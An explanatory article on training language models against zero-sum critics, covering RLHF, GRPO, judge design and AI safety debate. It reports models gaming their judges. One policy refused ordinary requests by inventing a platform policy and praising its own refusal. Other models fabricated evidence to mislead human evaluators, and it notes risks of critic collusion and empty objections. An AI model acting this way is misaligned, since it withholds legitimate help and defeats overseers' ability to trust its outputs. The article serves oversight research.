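# Zero-sum critics in preference training

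## What is a critic in preference training, and why reward it for finding errors?

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which the model learns from judgments of its own answers. A judge, either a person or another model, scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more common. A critic is a model that reads an answer before the judge scores it and writes an assessment for the judge, usually naming errors. Some training schemes reward the critic whenever the judge decides against the answer. Such a critic is called zero-sum because whatever it gains, the answering model loses. It is meant to address a weakness of ordinary preference training, in which the judge gets information only from the model being judged.

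### Learning from scores

A language model that has only been pretrained does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with the right name, then continued with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had undergone preference training, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

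OpenAI set the standard recipe for this change in behaviour with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. People then compare answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes an answer and outputs a single number for its quality. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which gives the recipe its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage, the policy (the model being trained) repeatedly generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

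How hard the algorithm pushes on an answer depends on its advantage, which is its score relative to some expectation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes the average of the group as the expectation. For answer *i* in a group of *G* answers,

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G,

and the standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.875, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.125, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.375, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.375. Correctness appears nowhere in the calculation. If the first answer is wrong and the fourth is right, the policy moves towards the wrong one all the same.

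Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same training loop but replaces the human raters with a language model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes two forms. The language model can supply the comparisons that train the reward model, or it can score the answers directly during reinforcement learning. On summarisation and dialogue, RLAIF performed about as well as human feedback. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the direct form at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They sampled a judge model eight times on each answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so a score of 0.875 means that seven of the eight votes were favourable.

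Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics with known solutions, developers can use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) without a judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this doesn't work for many tasks. Tests can show that code runs but not that it will be maintainable, and a single attempt at a long task can reach millions of tokens, far too many for a person to read in time to give a reward. They expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next generation, which would often mean a weaker model scoring a stronger one.

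### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in the measurement, without doing the task better. A judge's random errors mostly slow learning down, since they push the policy in no consistent direction. Systematic errors are more harmful. For example, if a judge favors confident-sounding answers, a confident wrong answer will sometimes outscore a hesitant right one. Training then makes confidence more common, so the judge sees more and more of the answers it is worst at judging. A policy stronger than its judge has more ways to exploit the judge's errors, because it can write answers whose faults the judge could find only by solving a problem it can't solve.

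Human evaluators can be misled in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and what reward it earns in training. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. In the set-up with a reward model built for the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the model's answers before training and 65.1% after it, on questions it got wrong both times. The model had learned to fabricate supporting evidence. The programming model wrote partly wrong code that still passed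 every test the evaluators devised. The evaluators were hurried and the models were small, but the researchers had designed none of the rewards to encourage deception.

AI judges can fail in stranger ways. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason at length before scoring with judges that score immediately. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold standard to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, trained policies against the smaller judges, and then evaluated the policies with the gold standard.

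Training with non-reasoning judges led to the familiar kind of reward hacking. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their gold-standard scores eventually fell steeply. Larger judges only delayed this decline. A penalty for drifting away from the original model, a common safeguard, did not prevent it either.

With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of the trained models, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped answering requests. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text, and typed an end-of-response marker. After the marker, still within its response, it added a note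 praising the refusal as correct and then wrote out the platform policy. It had invented this policy, whose clauses banned exactly what the user wanted. The researchers saw the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected by hand.

The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

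The study's figures also show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test reveals little about how well it works in training. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the gold standard, slightly above the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 85.9, yet the policies trained with the non-reasoning judge were the ones that collapsed when the gold standard scored them. Training pushes a policy toward answers on which its judge errs, and a fixed test set may hold few of those. Since the gold standard is itself a language model, the study is evidence about AI judges; a person would presumably have rejected the fake refusals.

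### A judge with one adviser

In all these experiments, the judge hears only one party, which argues for an answer and is rewarded for winning the judge's approval. Researchers who study the supervision of AI systems call this set-up consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested it with people. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story they had not read. A consultant who had read the story argued for one of the answers, and chance decided whether it was the right one. Judges chose correctly 74% of the time, and 52% of their mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

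Michael and colleagues meant this as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. It resembles RLHF in that a policy under preference training writes both the answer and the explanation recommending it, and no one is rewarded for pointing out a flaw. If the human annotators cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training produces a model that sounds truthful but may not be.

A consultant is only partly like a policy in training, because it is told to defend a wrong answer half the time, while the policy has no such instruction and may be right far more often than not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls consultancy a weak baseline for this reason, and also tests an open version in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Judges followed the adviser more often in this version than in an open debate, so training on their verdicts would be more likely to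 amplify wrong answers. More capable advisers seem to make the problem worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies a model judge that sees only the question and the answer as the closest match to plain RLAIF. In full consultancy, the policy also gives a speech defending its answer. On the paper's code and logic problems, consultancy made the judge more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. This is a problem for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning earns reward, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

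### The missing opponent

The answerer writes a solution. The critic reads the question and the solution, then raises objections, for example that the fourth line divides by a quantity that could be zero. The judge can then check that line instead of searching the whole solution for a fault. Because accepting wrong answers is a worse mistake than rejecting correct ones, developers have a reason to reward the critic specifically for objections.

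Developers could prompt a model for objections without rewarding it, but that critic would stay fixed while the answerer changes during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. They suggest that training a critic alongside the answerer could prevent this.

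Showing the judge a second answer does not replace a critic, because the second answer is also written to please the judge and does not point out the first one's faults. Liu and colleagues trained another policy with a judge that compared answers in pairs. The policy learned to add invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. Kenton and colleagues also tried pairwise comparison and found that it led to faster reward hacking than judging single answers.

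Developers can reward a critic in three ways. Under a zero-sum reward, the critic gains what the answerer loses. If the judge's votes give the answerer *r*, the critic gets 1 − *r* (strictly a constant sum, with the same incentives). Cooperative critique rewards the critic for a result that both sides share, such as a better revised answer or a correct verdict. In self-critique, a model assesses its own answer, and no opponent is rewarded for refuting it. A single set of weights can also play both roles under a zero-sum reward, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, so the reward, rather than the number of models, distinguishes self-critique.

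In reinforcement learning, "critic" also has an older, unrelated meaning. It refers to a value function, a network that estimates the policy's expected reward from its current position. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a principal algorithm for RLHF, compares the reward with the value function's prediction to get the advantage, which is the difference between them. This kind of critic outputs a number and does not write arguments for a judge. GRPO replaces it with the group average, so a training run can be "critic-free" in this sense and still include a critic that writes objections. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), for instance, is about removing value functions.

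A critic that writes text is often used only in training. At deployment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep the answerer's first response and discard the critic and any later exchanges. Since users never see the critiques, Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to let the critic lie, as long as the pressure it puts on the answerer leaves the answerer correct and aligned. This can work only if the judge tells real faults from invented ones often enough that right answers get more reward than wrong ones.

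The idea of training models to argue before a judge goes back to 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI safety debate. Models that write critiques followed between 2022 and 2024, including the self-critique work of Saunders and colleagues and OpenAI's CriticGPT. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) described an early attempt to train debaters. Full training runs against a rewarded critic came in 2025 and 2026.

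## How does a zero-sum reward train the answerer and the critic?

The answerer and the critic play a two-move game. The answerer receives a question and writes an answer *a*. The critic reads both and writes a critique *c*. The judge then reads all three and gives a score J(a, c) between 0 and 1, where 1 means full acceptance of the answer. The answerer's reward is J(a, c) and the critic's is 1 − J(a, c). Since the two rewards add up to 1, the critic can gain only by lowering the answer's score.

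### The answer that survives the strongest critique

The critic moves second and can fit its critique to the answer. A perfect critic would choose the critique that leaves the answer with the lowest score. A perfect answerer would expect this and choose the answer whose lowest score is as high as possible:

max_a min_c J(a, c)

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, describes the game's solution as the answer that "survives the strongest critique". Suppose one answer scores 0.9 after most critiques but 0.1 after a critique that exposes its one bad step, while a plainer answer scores 0.6 whatever the critic writes. In this game, an answer is worth its score after the strongest critique, so the first is worth 0.1 and the second 0.6.

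J measures the judge's opinion, so the surviving answer need not be true. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 critiques for each of many computer programs and recorded how likely a judge model was to accept the program after each critique. One program used a guessed formula to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The formula happened to match the sample case in the question. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on small networks, concluded that it matched all of them, and still insisted it was wrong. The judge's acceptance probability was 0.59. A stronger critique cited a network with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6 and the critic calculated 4, and the probability fell to 0.0. That network does refute the formula, but the critic also miscalculated, since the correct average is 5 (one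 step out, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other arm).

In another case, a program used a search method that can miss the cheapest option. Even the strongest critique included no input on which the program went wrong, and the program handled the critique's numerical examples correctly. A wrong answer can survive because its fault is too hard for the critic to demonstrate.

The link to truth is tighter if a validator replaces the judge. *RLAC* (2025), which introduces a training method of that name, starts from tasks where an answer must meet many criteria, such as a biography in which every fact must be correct. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer *a* meets criterion *c* and 0 if it does not. The answer is fully correct only if the product of all these values is 1. Since each value is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

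∏_c R(a, c) = min_c R(a, c)

Checking every criterion gives the same result as checking the one most likely to fail, and the critic's job is to name that one. With a perfect critic and validator, the answerer that wins this game is the one most likely to be fully correct. A real critic will miss some faults, and the answers containing them will pass.

### One training step

No model can search every possible answer and critique, so training approximates the game with samples. Kenton and colleagues do this with a single policy that plays both roles under different prompts. For each question, they randomly choose which role to train. If they choose the answerer, the policy writes several answers and one critique of each. If they choose the critic, the policy writes one answer and several critiques of it. Only the texts from the chosen role count towards the update, so roughly half of each batch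 trains the answerer and half trains the critic. This also makes the comparison between critiques fair, since they all address the same answer and none can earn a higher reward by having an easier target.

The judge, whose weights stay fixed, then votes eight times on each exchange, so six votes for the answerer give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces the randomness in the judgement but cannot remove a bias that all eight votes share. Kenton and colleagues also penalise critiques in proportion to how far they exceed a word limit, and a player that breaks the required format for its private reasoning gets −1 instead of its reward. The opponent doesn't receive what these penalties take away, so the final rewards are not exactly constant-sum.

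The procedure then converts rewards into advantages and adjusts the weights. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the core of the update as

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where x is the prompt, y_i is one of G sampled texts, A_i is its advantage and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(y_i | x) points in the direction that most increases the probability of y_i. A positive advantage therefore makes a text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the roles share one policy, both sets of updates change the same weights, and the prompt tells the model which role to play. If there are two policies, each receives only the updates for its own role.

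### Separate averages for the two roles

An advantage is a reward minus an average, and the two roles need separate averages. Suppose answers currently earn 0.75 on average and critiques 0.25. In one exchange the answerer earns 0.60 and the critic 0.40, so the answer did worse than usual and the critique did better. Subtracting each role's own average gives the answer an advantage of −0.15 and the critique +0.15. The average over both roles is always 0.50, because the two rewards add up to 1. Subtracting that instead would give the answer +0.10 and the critique −0.10, so both advantages would have the wrong sign.

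Over enough samples these mistakes would cancel out, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged (*Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, 2026). But training uses small samples, and a poorly chosen constant makes each update noisier. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a study of training several language-model agents together, shows that subtracting a single average from all the agents' rewards can inflate the gradients of any agent whose typical reward is far from that average, sometimes enough to destabilise the system.

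In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained single models to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with the rules of each game deciding the winner. Their method keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game, because a role can have a built-in advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. When they removed these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the averages in place, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

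In an extreme case, the learning signal disappears. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, consider a model whose single output contains both players' strategies. If the output earns *r* in one role and −*r* in the other, and both rewards enter the same group, the two advantages are equal and opposite. Both multiply the same gradient, so the updates cancel exactly. Nie and colleagues limit this result to outputs that serve both roles. An answerer and a critic write different texts, so their updates don't cancel in this way.

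### A worked example

Suppose the answerer writes a correct answer and a wrong but more fluent answer to the same question. The table gives invented scores for both answers in four situations. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the two scores in that row.

| What the judge reads | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Advantage of correct answer | Advantage of wrong answer |
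|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers alone | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
| Each answer with the best accurate critique | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Each answer with an emphatic, empty critique | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Each answer with an empty critique that hurts the correct one more | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.075 | +0.075 |

Without a critic, training makes the wrong answer more likely. The accurate critique reverses this by lowering the wrong answer's score much more than the correct answer's. The correct answer's score also falls because the critic has to object to something.

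The critic learns to write such critiques through its own training. Suppose it writes two critiques of the wrong answer. One identifies the mistake and lowers the score to 0.25, which earns the critic 0.75. The other is vague and leaves the score at 0.65, which earns it 0.35. The average reward is 0.55, so the advantages are +0.20 and −0.20. Training on them makes the critic more likely to identify mistakes.

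The same rule rewards the emphatic, empty critique even more. On the correct answer, the critic gets a reward of 0.95 for the empty critique and 0.50 for the accurate one. The average is 0.725, so the empty critique has an advantage of +0.225. Once the critic uses it for every answer, both answers score 0.05 and the answerer no longer learns which was better. The game still works as defined, because the "strongest" critique is the one that lowers the score most, whether or not it is honest.

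If the empty critique works better against the correct answer, the signal changes sign, and training favours the wrong answer exactly as strongly as it did without a critic. This could happen if, for example, the correct answer admits a doubt that the critic can quote.

Two answers with the same expected score of 0.05 would often receive different scores by chance. With eight independent votes on each answer, each with a 5% chance of being favourable, the scores would tie about half the time. Otherwise luck would put one answer ahead, typically by a single vote. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that a tied group gives every member an advantage of zero, so the ties are harmless. The chance differences do more damage under standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, this turns any difference into advantages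 of +1 and −1, so one stray vote counts as much as the gap between 0.50 and 0.25. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, proves that the division amplifies noise when rewards in a group barely differ. For this reason, *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), which trains models that check image captions, subtracts the average but omits the division.

### When training favours correct answers

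For the answerer to improve, correct answers must still outscore wrong ones after the strongest critique of each:

min_c J(correct answer, c) > min_c J(wrong answer, c)

Rad and colleagues worked out what follows when this holds or fails. They studied an imperfect checker that accepts or rejects each answer, without a critic, but the result applies to any source of scores. Let D be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong answer. Under GRPO, p changes over time at the rate

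dp/dt = −η (D/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except D is positive as long as the policy writes some answers of each kind, so the sign of D settles the direction. If D is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If D is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if D is negative, wrong answers take over. Treating the scores in the worked example as acceptance rates, D is −0.15 without a critic, +0.25 with accurate critiques, 0 when both answers score 0.05, and −0.15 again in the last row.

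Rad and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards at different rates. Accuracy rose when D was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that, for any positive D, noise slows learning but doesn't change the end result.

That prediction is too optimistic if the policy can find weaknesses in its judge. The basic model treats all wrong answers alike, but some will fool the judge more than others. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.50 after critique, an ordinary wrong answer scores 0.20 and a polished wrong answer scores 0.60. The correct answer beats the wrong answers' average of 0.40, but the advantages are +0.07 for the correct answer, −0.23 for the ordinary wrong one and +0.17 for the polished one, so training reinforces the polished wrong answer most. As it becomes more common, the average for wrong answers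 rises and D eventually turns negative. Correct answers therefore have to outscore every kind of wrong answer the policy can find, and an average measured before training can't show that they will. D can also change because the critic changes. Rad and colleagues note that if the source of rewards evolves along with the policy, their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

If the policy never writes a correct answer to a question, p is 1 and the formula gives a rate of change of zero. A critic can therefore help training select a correct answer only after the answerer has produced one.

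### Why a harsh judge can still be useful

An advantage depends on how answers compare within a group, so the overall level of the scores doesn't matter. Scores of 0.50 and 0.25 give advantages of +0.125 and −0.125, and so do scores of 0.30 and 0.05. In the second case the judge rejects the correct answer 70% of the time, but the answerer receives the same update. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap, leaving only the ranking. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps still affect how much each answer contributes to the update.

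A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value in training. Suppose only one answer in ten is correct. A judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but it gives every answer the same score, so the answerer learns nothing. A judge that accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones is right only 87.5% of the time, but it favours correct answers. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point about debate training. The answerer can become more accurate even if the judge does not, provided that the judge's scores are consistently informative on average.

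A critic that pushes the judge towards rejection doesn't harm the answerer's training if it lowers every score by the same amount. It does harm when scores bunch together near zero, where a few random votes can outweigh the real difference between answers, or when it lowers the scores of correct answers more than those of wrong ones.

### Design choices

The max-min objective leaves several choices to the developer.

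A judge can assess any objection in words, including a complaint that code will be hard to maintain, but empty objections may persuade it. A validator avoids this problem by using an outside check to test whether a fault is real. In *RLAC*, the critic proposes one specific fault, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that a program will mishandle. The critic gets 1 if the validator confirms the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and the answerer gets the opposite. RLAC then uses direct preference optimisation, which pairs answers that passed with answers that failed and makes the passing ones relatively more likely. The method requires a reliable check for every kind of fault the critic may raise. An answer with one small error also gets the same 0 as an answer full of errors if the critic finds a real fault in each. If the critic finds a real fault in every answer to a question, the answerer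 learns nothing from that question because there is no passing answer for comparison.

**Frozen or co-trained critic.** The answerer can learn which faults a frozen critic overlooks. *SPIRAL* shows this pattern in games, where a model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent won none of its games early in training and 62.5% later, while its reasoning gains levelled off. A co-trained critic is rewarded for finding the faults that the answerer has started to get away with, but also for finding new ways to sway the judge. Results so far conflict on whether co-training is worth this risk. Kenton and colleagues found no improvement over plain RLAIF with frozen critics in preliminary runs, whereas Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic brought most of the benefit when selecting among sampled answers and critiques without updating any weights.

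Co-training also makes rewards harder to interpret. If both players improve at the same pace, the answerer's average reward stays flat. To detect progress, Kenton and colleagues matched saved versions of each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. If an answerer beats an old critic more often than its predecessor did, it has improved, even if its reward against the current critic hasn't changed.

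The answerer and the critic can share one policy or use separate ones. Kenton and colleagues estimate that separate policies would double the memory needed. With a shared policy, what the model learns about finding errors may also help it avoid them, but the two roles can interfere with each other's learning. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for their two-player runs than for the single-player baseline. Separate policies, as in *RLAC*, avoid this interference. Sharing weights may also make it easier for the answerer and the critic to collude.

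**Reply or no reply.** In the two-move game the critic has the last word. The developer can add a third move in which the answerer writes a reply *b*, which changes the objective to

max_a min_c max_b J(a, c, b)

The best critique is now the one that still lowers the answer's score after the best reply. This should weaken invented objections, because the answerer can point out that a quoted line doesn't exist or work through the supposed counterexample. In the worked example, if replies raised the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.45 but the wrong one only to 0.20, the advantages would return to +0.125 and −0.125. A reply can also rescue a wrong answer, because the answerer earns the same reward whether the objection it persuades the judge to dismiss is valid or invented. Adding a reply also divides training among more turns. When Kenton and colleagues add one, their procedure picks one of three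 turns at random, so only about a third of the training goes to the first answer, whose accuracy they measure.

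## When does training against a critic amount to debate?

Training an answerer against a zero-sum critic can be a very short form of AI safety debate, in which two AI agents argue before a judge. Whether it creates the same incentives depends on what the answerer is allowed to choose, what the critic can find and what the judge can check.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, the system can give its opening answer without holding a debate.

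Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only the line of argument that the agents think will decide the question, without surveying every destination. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still see who won.

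The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies should lose to an opponent that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will therefore be honest at the game's equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. They treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### What a judge can settle with help

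To estimate how much debate could add to a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| What the judge receives | When the outcome is yes | Complexity class |
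|---|---|---|
| The question q alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One persuasive answer x | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| An answer x and one critique y | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating statements | The first player can secure a 1 whatever the second player does | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that the judge can solve unaided, such as whether a column of numbers adds up to a given total. NP contains yes-or-no problems, such as whether a school can build a timetable without clashes, where the judge can quickly check a proposed solution even if finding one is hard. Irving and colleagues match NP to single-agent reinforcement learning, which is the setup in ordinary preference training.

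The complexity class Σ₂P adds a critic who replies once to the answerer. Suppose the judge can compare any two holiday destinations but can't check them all. The answerer names a destination, and the critic names a better one if one exists, so the answerer wins only by naming the best. This is the two-move game's max-min objective, with scores limited to 0 and 1.

PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding which player wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. A debate with a fixed number of turns falls between Σ₂P and PSPACE. Each class in the table contains the one above it, and most complexity theorists believe each is strictly larger, though nobody has proved it.

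These results assume players with unlimited computing power who always make the best move, and a judge who applies H without error. The PSPACE theorem also lets the designer choose the judge. For every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge exists for which optimal debate gives the right answer. A particular person or language model may not be such a judge. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect trained agents to solve everything in PSPACE.

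### Conditions for a single critique

An answer followed by one critique corresponds to the Σ₂P row, so in the ideal case it is a two-turn debate. A real training run has the same incentives only under certain conditions, which an example can illustrate. A tenant in the third month of a lease asks whether she can leave early. The answerer says yes, citing clause 4, which allows her to leave on two months' notice. Clause 19 suspends that right for the first year, but the judge hasn't read the lease.

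The answerer and the critic must receive opposite rewards from the same verdict. Suppose the judge accepts the answer with probability 0.8 before learning of clause 19 and 0.1 afterwards. With zero-sum rewards, citing the clause raises the critic's reward from 0.2 to 0.9. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses this reward rule and argues that it justifies self-play training, because under a sound debate protocol the player arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward. If the developer instead rewarded the critic for comments that seemed helpful, a polite note about wording might be rewarded as highly as citing clause 19. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but rejected the idea because the developer has no independent definition of honesty to reward, so the agents could tell consistent lies together.

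The answerer must be free to choose its position. If the developer made it argue that the tenant can leave, it could improve only by defending that position better, perhaps by drawing attention away from clause 19. If it can choose, it can earn a higher reward by writing that the tenant must wait until the first year ends. Irving and colleagues stress that their game forces no one to lie, since both agents may defend the same answer. A zero-sum critic has less freedom, because it earns a higher reward from a rejection even when the answer is right.

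The answerer should have to keep to its answer once it has chosen one. Irving and colleagues tested the effect of such a commitment using images of handwritten digits and a judge network that saw only six pixels of each. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two players then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The players used a search algorithm and could not lie about a pixel's value, so the experiment shows the value of commitment in a much simpler setting than language. An answerer that writes its answer before the critique is committed in this way, unless a later reply lets it reinterpret what it wrote.

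The critic must be able to find the flaw. One that reads only the first ten pages of the lease may never reach clause 19. Irving and colleagues therefore want players of similar strength, since a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same weights for both roles makes their general abilities equal, but finding an error can still take more work than writing the argument that contains it.

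The judge must be able to check the flaw once the critic has pointed it out. The judge can look up clause 19 and read it. But if the error lay in how courts interpret "reasonable notice", the judge might not be able to tell a correct objection from an incorrect one, and the critic would gain little by being right. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy in tests on code, logic and mathematics when the judge was above a capability threshold.

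Training must bring both players close to their best replies. A critic that complains only about spelling teaches the answerer to write tidy answers, whether or not they are correct. The critic has to cite clause 19 often enough to affect the answerer's reward, and the answerer has to sometimes try the correct answer.

Finally, the answerer needs a right of reply if the judge can't check critiques directly. Suppose the critic attacks a correct answer by citing clause 23 of a lease that ends at clause 20. A judge with access to the lease can see that the clause doesn't exist, but a judge who reads only the exchange needs the answerer or a validator to point it out.

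### Where one critique falls short

For some wrong answers, no single critique can point to an error that the judge can check. Suppose the answerer claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but can't test all of them. If the critic states the correct total, the judge can't check that claim either.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how more turns help. Suppose the answerer gives a total for the primes below 100. It must also say how many are below 50, which fixes the count in each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, so the critic picks that half and the answerer splits it again. After about seven splits, they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. Each further split doubles the range a debate can cover, so the debate stays short even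 when the range is very large. If the total is correct and the answerer stays honest, the critic can't win by picking either half.

This method works because the counts add up exactly. Small errors spread over an estimate are harder to expose. If a forecast multiplies 30 quantities and each is 2% too high, the result is 81% too high, but a critic that points out one 2% error will sound pedantic. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. They also suggest having one player summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. They aren't sure that either would work in general.

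A critique may also need refuting, and so may the refutation. In the holiday example, the passport objection looks decisive until the reply about the expedited service, and that reply would fail if the passport office were closed. One can check whether a debate is long enough by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. Irving and colleagues consider that the debate isn't working if the opinion still reverses at the end.

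### Flaws that neither side can locate

Longer debates are also vulnerable to what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They tested the 2018 game with human judges and debaters and changed its rules to fix several faults, but reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build such an argument. They had no remedy and thought these arguments might be an important limit on debate.

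Prime numbers again provide the standard example. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose the answerer claims that x itself is prime. Both players can use a fast test to show that this is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The answerer divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the critic would have to factor x to know which one. No known method can do this in a reasonable time, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Whichever range the critic picks, the answerer can divide it again, and the critic will probably end up at a number that isn't a factor.

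In this case, the judge could run the fast test and ignore the argument. The problem is harder when the critic has good reason to think a conclusion is wrong but has no shortcut the judge would accept. If the judge upholds every argument in which the critic can't find an error, obfuscated arguments win. But rejecting every argument the critic merely doubts would also reject long, correct ones.

### Prover-estimator debate

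In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a protocol in which the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. The answerer, called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same amount. The estimator's probabilities are checked against its own later ones in every round but the last, when they are checked against human judgement.

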